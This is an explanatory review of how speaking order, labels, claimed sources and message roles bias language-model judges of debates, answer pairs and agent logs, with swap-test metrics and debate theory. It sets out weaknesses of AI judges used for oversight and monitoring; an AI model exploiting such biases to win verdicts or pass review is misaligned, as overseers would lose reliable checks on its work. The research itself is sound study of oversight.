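# How speaking order, names and claimed roles bias AI judges of debates and agent transcripts

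## What an AI judge reads, and how bias is measured

A judge model is a language model that gives a verdict or score on a piece of text, which may come from people, other models or the judge itself. A language model is a system, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that reads a prompt and writes a continuation. Companies and researchers use judge models because human judges are slow and expensive. The practice took hold after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared the verdicts of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, with those of human raters. GPT-4 agreed with the humans more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another. In the same experiments, however, the verdict often changed when the two answers being compared swapped places in the prompt. Researchers have since studied how much verdicts depend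 on order, names and claimed roles when the content stays the same.

A judge model's most common job is to compare answers. It reads a question and two replies, then picks the better reply or declares a tie. Developers use these verdicts to rank competing models.

Judge models also decide debates. In *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, Liu, Liu and He (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to pick the winners of debates that people had held on debate.org. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), models acted as legal decision-makers while other models argued for the two parties.

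A third job is reviewing what agents did. An agent is a model that can take actions as well as answer questions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. A judge model reads the log and decides whether the agent stayed within its instructions and did nothing dangerous. The log mixes a person's requests, program output and the agent's stated reasons, so the judge has to keep track of where each part came from.

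In each of these jobs, the judge reads a transcript, the written record of the exchange. Besides the arguments, the transcript includes speaker labels and has a particular order and format.

### Debate and consultancy

Debate is a protocol in which two models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a form of scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise systems that know more or reason better than their supervisors. Ordinary training from human feedback rewards a model for answers that people prefer, and *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) notes that people often prefer a flattering or persuasive answer to a true one. In a debate, an equally capable opponent has an incentive to point out flaws, so the judge only needs to follow the dispute. *On scalable oversight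 with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) describes the hope that in every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone), both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) imitated the gap between judge and debaters by giving only the debaters a short story to read. After three rounds, model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%, against 48% and 60% with no debate to read. On tasks where the judge was not missing a text, however, Kenton and colleagues found little or no gain over letting the weaker judge answer alone.

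Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one model argues for an assigned answer, the judge may question it, and the judge then decides whether to accept that answer. The consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time, so the judge gains nothing by always trusting it. Kenton and colleagues intend this as a worst case of training from human feedback, in which the rater cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. They concede that arguing for a falsehood so often makes consultancy a rather weak baseline. The difference in accuracy between debate and consultancy measures what an opponent adds. In Khan and colleagues' reading test, model judges reached 54% accuracy with consultancy and human judges 78%. Consultancy removes the rival speaker, but the judge still sees a list of two answers and can favour whichever comes first.

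Debate can work as oversight only if the judge responds to the arguments. If verdicts depend on a debater's label or place in the prompt, training on them rewards debaters for something other than being right.

### Six cues around the same arguments

Suppose someone told an AI agent to free space on a company's server, and the agent deleted a folder. In the invented transcript below, two models debate whether the deletion was safe.

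| Part of the prompt | What the judge reads | Cue |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Was the deletion safe? Option 1: yes. Option 2: no. | Presentation position: "yes" stands before "no" |
| Heading of the opening speech | Speaker A, defender, text by Model X | Side label, assigned role, source label |
| Opening speech | Nobody had opened the folder in two years, and the user asked for space. | Speaking order: this side goes first |
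| Heading of the closing speech | Speaker B, critic, text by a security engineer | Side label, assigned role, source label |
| Closing speech | The folder held the only copy of last year's invoices, and the agent never checked. | Speaking order: this side goes last |
| Format | The whole record reaches the judge in a user message | Message role: it could have come as the output of a tool |

Speaking order is who speaks first and who speaks last in the exchange. Presentation position is where an answer or option appears in the judge's prompt, regardless of who spoke first. A side label is a party's name in the debate, such as A, B, Pro or Con. A source label attributes a text to a source, such as a named model, a person or an expert. The assigned role is a party's task, here to defend or criticise the agent. The message role is the slot in a chat format through which text reaches the model.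 Chat formats commonly have four message roles: system for standing instructions, user for a person's requests, assistant for the model's own earlier words, and tool for program output.

Speaking order, names and claimed roles can all change without changing the two speeches. For example, the folder held the only copy of the invoices whether the critic is labelled A or B.

In the table, though, the critic speaks last, is labeled B and argues for the second option. If a judge rules against the agent, but rules for it once the sides have traded places, something other than the evidence changed the verdict. A plain swap can't show which of the three cues was responsible, because it changes them all together. Each cue can be true or false of the critic, which makes eight possible arrangements, and the swap compares only two of them.

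Published debate experiments often tie a debater's label to its speaking order. When Khan and colleagues swapped sides, each answer's place in the list, its debater's letter and its place in every round all changed together. In the debates of Kenton and colleagues, the debater Alice always appears before the debater Bob. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues always had Side A speak first. Side A argued for the true culprit in only two of their four detective stories, so neither the label nor the speaking order predicted the right answer.

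To separate the sources of bias, Liu, Liu and He swapped the order in which the final instruction named the two sides, tried different pairs of labels (A and B, 1 and -1, Pro and Con), and balanced their debates so that each side opened and won equally often. GPT-3.5 favoured the side named second in the instruction, the label B over the label A, and the side that spoke last. In an ordinary debate where B speaks last and is named second, all three biases would favour B.

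Bias toward one cue can also look like bias toward another. Zheng and colleagues gave Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, pairs of very similar answers in both orders, and it favoured the first answer in 75% of cases. When they renamed the two assistants, it favoured the first answer in 11% of cases and the second in 29%. Much of the apparent preference for the first position was therefore a preference for the name "Assistant A".

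### Bias and the swap test

A judge model is biased when a cue that carries no information about the right answer changes its verdict. An experiment can show that a cue caused the change by varying only that cue. Whether the cue carries information has to be argued, since a closing speaker may have answered an objection and an expert's name may be real evidence. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a general procedure on this idea in *Justice or Prejudice?*. They record the verdict on a prompt, edit the prompt without changing whether the answers are correct, and record the verdict again. The edit might attach a well-known model's name or an invented citation, for instance. They count a bias if the verdict changes.

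The simplest such procedure is the swap test, in which the AI judges the same material twice with only the order or the labels exchanged. The test doesn't require knowing the right answer. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) points out that reversing two summaries cannot change which is better, so a verdict that changes with the order is wrong in at least one order.

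In a hypothetical test, a judge sees 100 pairs of answers, each in both orders, and must choose a winner each time. On 60 pairs, the same answer wins both times, so the judge picked a different slot each time and followed the content. On 30 pairs the judge picks the first slot both times, and on 10 it picks the second slot both times, so each answer wins once. The flip rate is the share of swap tests in which the choice follows the slot or label rather than the content. Here it is (30 + 10) / 100, or 40%.

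Zarei and colleagues call this number the "swap-flip rate", while *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) lists it as the "conflict rate". *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports its complement, "position consistency", which would be 60% here. If the judge may also declare a tie, it can call a tie in one order and name a winner in the other, so the count needs a rule for these cases. Zarei and colleagues count them as disagreement too, but separately from full reversals.

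The flip rate does not show which slot the judge favours. The split does, with 30 pairs favouring the first slot and 10 the second. Preferring an answer because of where it appears is called position bias, and it can be measured in several ways. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measures how far the first slot's share of all verdicts is from one half. In the example, the first slot gets 60 verdicts from the 60 consistent pairs and another 60 from the 30 first-slot pairs. That makes 120 of 200 verdicts, or 60%, so the position bias is 0.10. Shi and colleagues use a "preference fairness" score that runs from -1 (always the first slot) to +1 (always the second). For two answers and a forced choice, their formula reduces to the second-slot count minus the first-slot count, divided by the number of pairs, which here is (10 - 30) / 100, or -0.20.

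Both numbers are necessary because a judge can flip often without leaning either way. If the 40 flips had split 20 and 20, the flip rate would still be 40%, but the lean would be zero. In the legal cases of *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, one configuration of GPT-5.1 had almost no lean, choosing the party presented first 50.9% of the time, but reversing the parties and their arguments changed the result in 17.2% of trials.

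Some flips are noise. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that verdicts changed between identical calls even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words. The paper also calls the rate of these changes a "flip rate", although the order stays the same. A judge that tossed a fair coin for every verdict would flip on about 50 of 100 pairs, around 25 towards each slot. A swap test should therefore be accompanied by a repeat test, in which the judge sees the same pair in the same order several times. Shi and colleagues ran one and call the result "repetition stability". Noise that ignores position adds about equally to both counts. If each of the 40 flips in the example were equally likely to go towards either slot, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur only about twice in a thousand tries.

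A stable judge can still be biased. One that always picked the first slot would give the same verdict every time it saw a pair in the same order, but would reverse that verdict whenever the order was swapped. Norman and colleagues found that two of the 21 judges they examined, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave almost perfectly repeatable verdicts but had the strongest position bias.

### Why accuracy can hide a lean

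A lean of 30 to 10 often doesn't reduce accuracy. Suppose the judge sees each pair once, is right on all 60 pairs where it follows the content, and the right answer stands first in half the pairs of every kind. The judge gets those 60 right, plus 15 of the 30 where it picks the first slot regardless and 5 of the 10 where it picks the second, for an accuracy of 80%. A judge whose flips split 20 and 20 also scores 80% (60 + 10 + 10), as does a judge with all 40 flips towards the first slot (60 + 20). Balancing the positions cancels the lean's effect on average accuracy, but each verdict on those 40 pairs still depends on where the right answer stands.

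In Kenton and colleagues' debates, the judges often favoured one position, but mean accuracy was about the same when they judged both orders as when positions were assigned at random.

If the order of the answers isn't balanced, the judge's lean toward one position distorts its average score. The judge in the example scores 90% (60 + 30) when the right answer always comes first, but 70% when it always comes second. Khan and colleagues warn that position bias can inflate a judge's accuracy in this way, so their main experiments use both orders. Kenton and colleagues learned from Khan's team that, where the team had used a single order, the right answer always came first.

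The arithmetic also implies that a judge is right about half the time on pairs where the answer order changes its verdict. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) confirmed this by comparing four judges with the reference answers of JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs labeled with which answer is correct. The judges matched the reference 47–51% of the time on pairs where the order changed the verdict, and only 60–69% of the time on the other pairs. The assumption that a judge is right whenever it is consistent therefore overstates its accuracy.

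## When speaking order and source should affect a verdict

Speaking order and a speaker's identity can sometimes be evidence, yet every change of verdict in a swap test counts against the judge. Game theorists and philosophers have worked out when a judge should consider either.

### The judge that debate assumes

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) has a human judge pick the debater who gave the most true and useful information. It relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In one example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may change their mind after every statement. The debate ends when one side resigns because it no longer expects to win the judge back.

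The judge therefore never has to compare Alaska and Bali in full, but it must be right about the point where the argument stops. In the mathematical version, a fast, fixed checking procedure replaces the human judge. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect debaters, such a judge could settle any problem in PSPACE, a very large class that includes perfect play in Go with a limited number of turns. They don't assume people judge this well. They worry that people favour what they already believe, and write that debate is not working if each new statement still reverses the judge's view at the end of the debate.

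They also expected that going first might help or hurt a debater. In their one experiment, two players saw a handwritten digit, and one argued for the true digit while the other argued for a false one. They took turns revealing pixels to an image classifier, which acted as the judge. With four pixels, the honest player won 68.4% of games when it moved second and 51.0% when it moved first. The classifier saw only the finished set of pixels, so it could not have favoured the latest one. The second player gained because it could choose each pixel after seeing the opponent's. When the dishonest player had to name its false digit in advance, the honest player won 86.7% of games moving second and 83.8% moving first.

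### Feature debate and the last word

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a solvable model of this kind of game. In a feature debate, the world is a list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The question is about a quantity that depends on those features, such as the probability that an action was safe. Both debaters know every feature. Each states an answer, and chance decides who begins. They then take turns revealing features until each has revealed N. They have no reason to lie about a feature, since the judge could check it and punish a false report.

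The judge starts with correct probabilities for the features and updates its estimate by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Its one simplification is to ignore that the debaters chose what to reveal. A debater's payoff is the distance between the judge's final estimate and the opponent's answer, minus the distance between that estimate and the debater's own answer.

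In the deleted folder example again, now with one speech for each side, two things could have made the deletion harmful. The folder might have held invoices, which matters unless a copy exists elsewhere. A payroll program might also have needed the folder, which matters unless the program can rebuild it. The judge gives each of these four facts an independent 10% chance of being true, so before the debate it estimates an 83% chance that the deletion was safe. In reality all four are true, so the deletion was safe.

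| Last speaker | Opening speech | Estimate after it | Closing speech | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | Defender: a copy of the invoices exists | 91% | Critic: the payroll program needed the folder | 10% |
| Defender | Critic: the folder held invoices | 9% | Defender: a copy exists | 91% |

Both debaters argue as well as they can. If the defender opens, they can answer only one of the two objections in advance, and the critic then raises the other. The payroll program can rebuild the folder, but neither debater has a speech left to say so. If the critic opens, the defender answers whichever objection the critic raised.

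Suppose the defender's stated answer was 90% and the critic's was 10%. If the defender speaks last, the judge ends at 91%, and the defender's payoff is (0.91 - 0.10) - (0.91 - 0.90) = 0.80. If the critic speaks last, the judge ends at 10%, and the critic's payoff is also 0.80.

This is Kovařík and Carey's last-mover result. Let L be the judge's final estimate when the debater arguing for a low number speaks last, and H the estimate when the debater arguing for a high number does. With optimal play, L is never above H. If both answers lie between L and H, the second debater's expected payoff equals the gap between the two answers. In the example, L is 10%, H is 91% and the gap between the answers is 0.80.

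Randomising the speaking order is fair to the debaters but doesn't ensure that their answers are true. Every answer between L and H then earns the same on average, so a debater loses nothing by giving the one furthest from the truth. Even in the best case, where the truth lies midway between L and H, that answer can be wrong by half the distance between them. In the folder example, a debater loses on average by being honest. Giving the true answer, 100%, against an opponent who says 10% earns 0.72 when speaking last and -0.90 when speaking first, an average of -0.09.

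Kovařík and Carey conclude from this that if reversing the order changes the payoffs significantly, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. But unchanged payoffs don't show that the debate is tracking the truth. Suppose the deletion was safe only if ten conditions all held, the judge gives each an independent 50% chance, and all ten did hold. With one speech each, the defender can establish one condition and the critic can talk about something irrelevant. The judge then wrongly gives the deletion only a 1 in 512 chance of having been safe, whoever speaks last.

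For some questions, speaking order shouldn't matter. When the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, as is roughly true of the pros and cons of buying a car, the judge can add up their weights. Each side then does best by presenting its strongest points, regardless of what the other side says or when.

The model also helps to interpret swap tests. In a feature debate, the judge's estimate depends only on which facts the debaters revealed, so reordering two finished speeches would not change it. Speaking last is an advantage because debaters choose different speeches when the order changes. Rerunning a debate in the opposite order therefore mixes the effect of the debaters' strategy with any bias in the judge, whereas reordering a finished transcript holds the strategy fixed.

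### When the order is evidence

A judge who considers how speakers choose their arguments can have a good reason to care about order, even when the words are the same. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) describe two friends arguing over which of two television channels is better. An expert has written a report for each weekday. One friend cites Tuesday's report, which favours channel A. The other has time for one reply and cites Thursday's, which favours channel B. Because the second friend skipped Wednesday's report, a listener may well conclude that it favoured A. Of the 58 students Glazer and Rubinstein asked, about 69% thought Wednesday's report was a better reply to Tuesday's than Thursday's was.

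Glazer and Rubinstein's formal model has five equally important facts, each favouring one of two debaters. The listener wants to side with the debater whom more facts favour, but can hear only two arguments. The debaters can't lie. The rule that gives the fewest wrong verdicts has the debaters speak in sequence, and it is wrong in three of the 32 possible situations. The best rule is wrong in five if they speak simultaneously, and in four if only one of them speaks.

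Under every optimal rule, there is a pair of arguments where whichever comes first wins. In one such rule, only fact 2 counts as a successful answer to fact 1. If the second debater replies with fact 3 instead, the listener can infer that fact 2 favours the first debater. The first debater then has at least two of the five facts and needs only one of the remaining two for a majority, so it has a 75% chance of being right. Speaking order affects the verdict here because the listener reasons soundly about what the reply left out.

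Good reasoning doesn't always favour the last speaker either. *The First and Last Word in Debates* (D'Agostino and Seidmann, 2020) models trials in which the judge has unlimited memory and attention. If both sides can call the same witnesses, neither ever prefers to go first, and a side may prefer to go last. But a side can prefer to go first if the two sides have different witnesses. The second speaker can adapt to each case, but a rational judge takes that into account. If calling a particular witness would rescue the speaker in one case, the judge may find that choice suspicious in another. Going first can protect a side from this suspicion, because it must choose its evidence before seeing the other side's.

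### When the source is evidence

Knowing who is speaking can also justify a different verdict. Suppose the speeches about the folder leave the judge 70% sure that the deletion was safe, which puts the odds that it was unsafe at 3 to 7. The judge then learns that the critic is a security engineer who, when free to choose a side, chooses the right one in 80% of such disputes. The engineer would criticise an unsafe deletion 80% of the time and a safe one 20% of the time, so the criticism is four times as likely if the deletion was unsafe. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by four, giving 12 to 7, or a probability of about 63% that the deletion was unsafe. The judge should now rule against the agent.

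The calculation assumes that the engineer knows something the speeches don't contain. If the judge could check the whole argument for itself, the engineer's record would add little or nothing.

Now suppose a coin toss decides who plays the critic. The engineer is then equally likely to criticise a safe deletion and an unsafe one. The multiplier is one, so the judge should stay at 70% for "safe", and a judge that still multiplies by four is biased.

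Over many disputes like this one, a judge relying on the speeches alone is right 70% of the time. Giving proper weight to the side the engineer freely chose raises this to 80%. If the judge gives the same weight to the engineer's side when a coin toss decided it, accuracy falls to 50%. In half of those disputes, the engineer is on the side the speeches favour, and the judge is right 70% of the time. In the other half, the judge follows the engineer against the speeches and is right only 30% of the time.

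Debate experiments differ in whether a debater's identity helps the judge tell which answer is right. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the models had to argue for the right answer exactly half the time, so the judge could not infer the answer from which side a debater was on. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes an "open debate" setting, in which one debater chooses its position and the other has to oppose it. If the first debater usually chooses correctly, the judge has reason to consider which debater made the choice. Irving and colleagues also let debaters choose their answers, but they suggested running the same model on both sides, so that the model's name would not favor either answer.

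### Showing or hiding identities

*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) argues that ignoring sources is not a neutral default. When a judge can inspect a claim directly, as with a mathematical proof, it should ignore the author. But most of what AI systems read is testimony they cannot check, and there the speaker's expertise, motives and what they give up by taking a position all matter. If a conservative policy institute argues for a carbon tax, for example, its claim deserves to be taken more seriously because the institute may be giving something up by making it. A coin toss would also remove that reason, since an institute assigned to defend the tax has conceded nothing. Loi wants judges to assess three things separately: whether the source would plausibly have made the argument, how credible the source is, and how strong the argument is.

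The case for hiding identities is that a judge may give them the wrong weight. *First Impression Biases in the Performing Arts* (Droege, 2019) models an evaluator biased against one group of applicants. Above a certain level of bias, the evaluator itself does better with a blind audition, even though it gives up information about the applicants' ability. *Subjective Performance and the Value of Blind Evaluation* (Taylor and Yildirim, 2011) models a problem that can arise even without bias. An evaluator who can see ability holds people of low ability to a stricter standard than one that balances choosing good projects against encouraging effort.

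Hiding names may also lose little information in practice. CEPR's *What hiding applicant names reveals about discrimination in evaluations* (2025) describes a study that tracked conference submissions for five years. Scores from reviewers who couldn't see the authors' names were as good at predicting later citations and publication as scores from reviewers who could. Those reviewers were humans who could read the whole paper, so the result is weak evidence about claims that a judge can't check.

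There is a strong case for hiding names in a debate with randomly assigned sides, because they carry no information about the answer and can only mislead the judge. When judging an agent's log, however, a judge needs to know whether a request came from the user or from a web page, because that can determine whether the agent had permission to act.

### What theory cannot settle

None of these models predicts whether a particular judge favours one speaker, or which one. Kovařík and Carey note that real debates might favour the first speaker, whose framing can shape how a judge hears everything afterwards. *Causal Persuasion* (2026) derives a first-speaker advantage formally. In its model, the first person to give a listener a causal story is more likely to get it accepted, and may make the listener resistant to later ones. The paper contrasts this with a 2021 model by Schwartzstein and Sunderam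 that suggests an advantage for the last speaker.

Newer debate protocols have stronger guarantees. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) counts a protocol as successful if the answering AI is right on almost all questions in every equilibrium. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) goes further, with a protocol in which honesty is each player's best strategy on every individual question, whatever the other player does. But both treat the judge as a black box that rules on small claims, and they do not model how its rulings might depend on who is speaking. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) treats the rule for picking the winner as the designer's choice, but a language model judge already has its own tendencies, which researchers have to measure. Experiments have found order effects in both directions. *AI Debaters are More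 Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports a bias towards the second debater, while *When Order Matters* (2026) found that the first speaker had more influence when several models discussed a question among themselves.

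## Experiments that swap the order of two answers

A swap test is simplest when the judge compares two finished answers, because their wording stays the same in both orders.

Zheng and colleagues ran one of the early order-swapping tests in 2023. They had GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 opening questions of MT-Bench twice. MT-Bench is a test set covering writing, maths, coding and other common uses. Three judges compared each pair of answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65.0% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. When swapping changed the verdict, the judge had usually favoured whichever answer came first.

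These pairs are hard to judge, since even people sometimes couldn't tell the answers apart. But order could also reverse a comparison between different models. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2024) reports that, with ChatGPT as judge, the small open model Vicuna-13B could beat ChatGPT's own answers on 66 of 80 questions if the experimenters chose the order.

### Does closeness in quality cause the flips?

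Shi and colleagues extended the test to 15 judges from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families, all released by the end of 2024, and collected more than 150,000 verdicts. The judges compared answers from about 40 models with Vicuna-13B's answers on MT-Bench and with a human's solution on DevBench, a set of software development tasks. They did not see who had written each answer.

To measure repetition stability, the team gave each judge some of the prompts three times and averaged the share of each prompt's trials that produced the most common verdict. In the table, higher position consistency means fewer flips. Preference fairness is negative when a judge leans towards the first slot and positive when it leans towards the second.

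| Judge | Benchmark | Repetition stability | Position consistency | Preference fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | MT-Bench | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4 | DevBench | 0.97 | 0.83 | -0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | MT-Bench | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DevBench | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | MT-Bench | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | DevBench | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.75 |

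On DevBench, Claude 3 Haiku nearly always repeated its verdict when given the same prompt again, but it picked the same answer in both orders for only 23% of pairs. Judges' preference for a position also varied with the task. GPT-4 had almost no preference on MT-Bench but tended to prefer the answer shown first on DevBench, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to prefer the one shown second.

Shi and colleagues conclude that the gap in quality between two answers strongly affects position bias, while the length of the prompt hardly matters. They estimated the gap from the judges' own verdicts by measuring how far a model's win rate against the fixed opponent was from 50%, counting each inconsistent pair as half a win. Judges were more consistent when the win rate was further from 50%.

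Part of that relationship follows from how the gap is defined. If a judge flips on every pair, each pair counts as half a win and the measured gap is zero, however different the answers are. A 90% win rate requires the judge to be consistent on at least 80% of the pairs. The finding is plausible, but this measure can't establish how strong the effect is.

Swapping the order can also change a judge's verdict when one answer is right and the other wrong. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on two benchmarks. Its verdict changed on 32% of pairs from LLMBar, which has short comparisons of how well two replies follow an instruction. It changed on 51% of pairs from JudgeBench, where the questions are technical and one answer is correct. Position bias therefore seems to depend on whether the judge can tell which answer is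 better, even when the difference in quality is large.

### Recent judges on summaries and stories

In November 2026, Zarei and colleagues published a swap test of summaries. Four models each summarised 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. The longer of two first drafts won about 74% of the decided comparisons, so the team had the models revise their summaries to about a tenth of the article's length. The four summaries of each article made six pairs, or 1,200 pairs in all. Four judges compared every pair in both orders, once with the article before the summaries and once with the article after them.

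When the judges had to pick a winner, their flip rates ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. The table splits the flips by the slot the judge chose both times.

| Judge | Article first: chose first slot twice | Article first: chose second slot twice | Article last: chose first slot twice | Article last: chose second slot twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
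| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52% | 1% | 7% | 26% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11% | 17% | 10% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15% | 12% | 8% | 40% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19% | 6% | 11% | 12% |

Moving the article changed which summary position three of the four judges favoured. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge more often favoured the summary next to the article, although for GPT-OSS-120b with the article last the difference was only one point. A researcher who tried only one layout could have concluded that DeepSeek-V3.1 prefers whichever summary comes first or whichever comes last, depending on the layout.

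Zarei and colleagues think the judge falls back on position when it finds little else to separate two summaries. Pairs whose verdicts flipped were barely more similar in wording than pairs whose verdicts didn't. But all the pairs were already very similar, and similar wording doesn't guarantee equal quality, so this result neither confirms nor contradicts the link between flips and closeness in quality.

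Letting the judge answer "Equal" should help if near-ties cause the flips, and it reduced outright reversals in seven of the eight cases. But judges often answered "Equal" in one order and named a winner in the other. With those changes included, disagreement between the two orders rose in six cases. For GPT-5-mini with the article first, disagreement rose from 27% to 39%, although outright reversals fell to 13%.

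With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1's flip rate rose from 53% to 70% when "Equal" was offered as an option. It almost never chose "Equal", so the small change to the instructions had altered its choices between the two summaries. Under forced choice, asking for separate verdicts on accuracy, coverage, organisation and fluency also made flips more common in seven of the eight cases, and GPT-4o-mini's flip rate reached 82% with the article last.

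AI judges are similarly inconsistent when they compare stories. In April 2026, Lech Mazur, posting as @LechMazur (2026), released a benchmark in which judges compare two lightly edited versions of the same story in both orders. The median model flipped its choice when the order changed on 45% of the pairs where it made a clear choice, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the highest flip rate, 66%. On average, judges picked the first story 63% of the time and gave a story an extra 0.26 points on a seven-point scale when it came first. Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro had the lowest flip rate, 20%, but it reached a clear decision in both orders on only about 55% of the pairs. Because the two versions differ so little, these figures describe near-ties and would overstate how often order decides a comparison between a good story and a bad one.

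GPT-4 favoured the first answer in 2023, but some recent judges favour the second, so the direction of the bias can't be assumed. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined judges on SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human ratings. Among the 908 comparisons that the paper classed as biased for Claude Haiku 4.5, the model chose the second summary in both orders 794 times and the first only once. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 biased comparisons and a weaker preference, with 68 favouring the second summary and 38 the first.

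### The order of scores in a rubric

A judge can show position bias even when it scores a single text. Many evaluators use a rubric, which lists the possible scores and describes what earns each one. The judge picks a score from this list, much as in a multiple-choice test, so the order of the scores can affect its choice.

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested six open models with rubrics of five scores. They arranged the list of scores in ten different orders so that each score appeared exactly twice in every position. A judge that ignored position would therefore choose each position 20% of the time, whatever scores the texts deserved. On the SummEval summaries, Google's Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first position 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B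 was close to even.

These biases can change which reply wins. When Xu and colleagues ranked several replies to the same prompt by score, reordering the rubric changed the top reply on 15% to 41% of prompts. When the judge scored a text on several criteria at once, such as coherence and relevance, listing the criteria in a different order also shifted the scores, although each criterion kept the same scale.

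### Separating position bias from noise

A judge that changes its verdict on half of all pairs when the answers are swapped may simply be erratic. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured this inconsistency by having GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. The paper's "flip rate", the share of a pair's 50 verdicts that differed from the most common one, averaged 13.6%. Half the pairs had rates of no more than 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but eight of the 29 exceeded 20% for each judge. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the judges' average rates to 2.8% and 7.9%.

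The 13.6% probably overstates the noise, because Yagubyan also randomised the order of the answers between trials, so some of the variation may be position bias. The figure also isn't directly comparable with the flip rate of a swap test, which compares two verdicts. If a judge had two possible verdicts and departed from its usual one 13.6% of the time on every question, two of its calls would disagree about 23.5% of the time (2 × 0.136 × 0.864). The disagreement rate would be lower if the instability were concentrated in a few questions, as it is in Yagubyan's data.

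Zarei and colleagues got a cleaner baseline by repeating identical prompts for 50 of their articles, with the summaries placed before the article. If order had no effect, swapping the summaries would change the winner about as often as repeating the prompt does.

| Judge | Winner changes when the prompt repeats | Winner changes when the order swaps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.6% | 45.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4.1% | 32.7% |
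| GPT-5-mini | 12.8% | 48.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 14.9% | 23.7% |

Noise explains very little of GPT-4o-mini's flip rate, but it could explain more than half of GPT-OSS-120b's. GPT-OSS-120b's flips were also split almost evenly between the two slots in this layout, which is consistent with noise. The swap figures come from all 200 articles, but they were similar on the 50 that the team repeated.

The way researchers extract a verdict can also raise the flip rate. Some evaluation software compares the probabilities that the model gives to the two labels as its next token (a word or piece of a word), and records the more likely label as the verdict before the judge has written anything. But the judge may have been about to start reasoning instead of naming a winner. Villuri and colleagues found 924 answer pairs where this happened, across several tests of Qwen3 models. When they forced an immediate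 choice, the verdict flipped on 89.7% of these pairs, and all but two of those 829 flips favoured the first slot. When they let the judge write first, the verdict flipped on 47.5%. In most of the tests the forced choice changed accuracy by less than a percentage point, so someone checking only accuracy would not have noticed the problem.

### How causal attention could favour earlier text

Zheng and colleagues suspected that position bias came from either the training data or the left-to-right design of language models. Later researchers have worked out how the design could produce it.

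Nearly all current language models are transformers. In each layer of a transformer, a step called attention updates every token's internal representation with information from other tokens. Attention is usually causal, meaning that a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The model's representation of the second answer can therefore include information from the first, but not the other way around.

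This asymmetry grows from layer to layer. For example, a prompt might have only three tokens, one for the first answer, one for the second and one where the model forms its verdict. If each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and any earlier tokens, the verdict token is an equal mixture of all three after one layer. Half of the second answer's token now comes from the first answer, so after two layers the verdict token is 61% first answer, 28% second answer and 11% itself. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves more generally that causal attention gives earlier tokens a growing influence in deep networks.

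Other parts of the design counteract this. Position encoding, which gives the model each token's position, can weaken attention to distant text and so favour the most recent text. Residual connections carry each token's own representation forward to the next layer, so less of it is lost when attention mixes tokens together. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, analyse these effects together and find that they often produce a U-shaped pattern, in which the start and end of a prompt have more influence than the middle.

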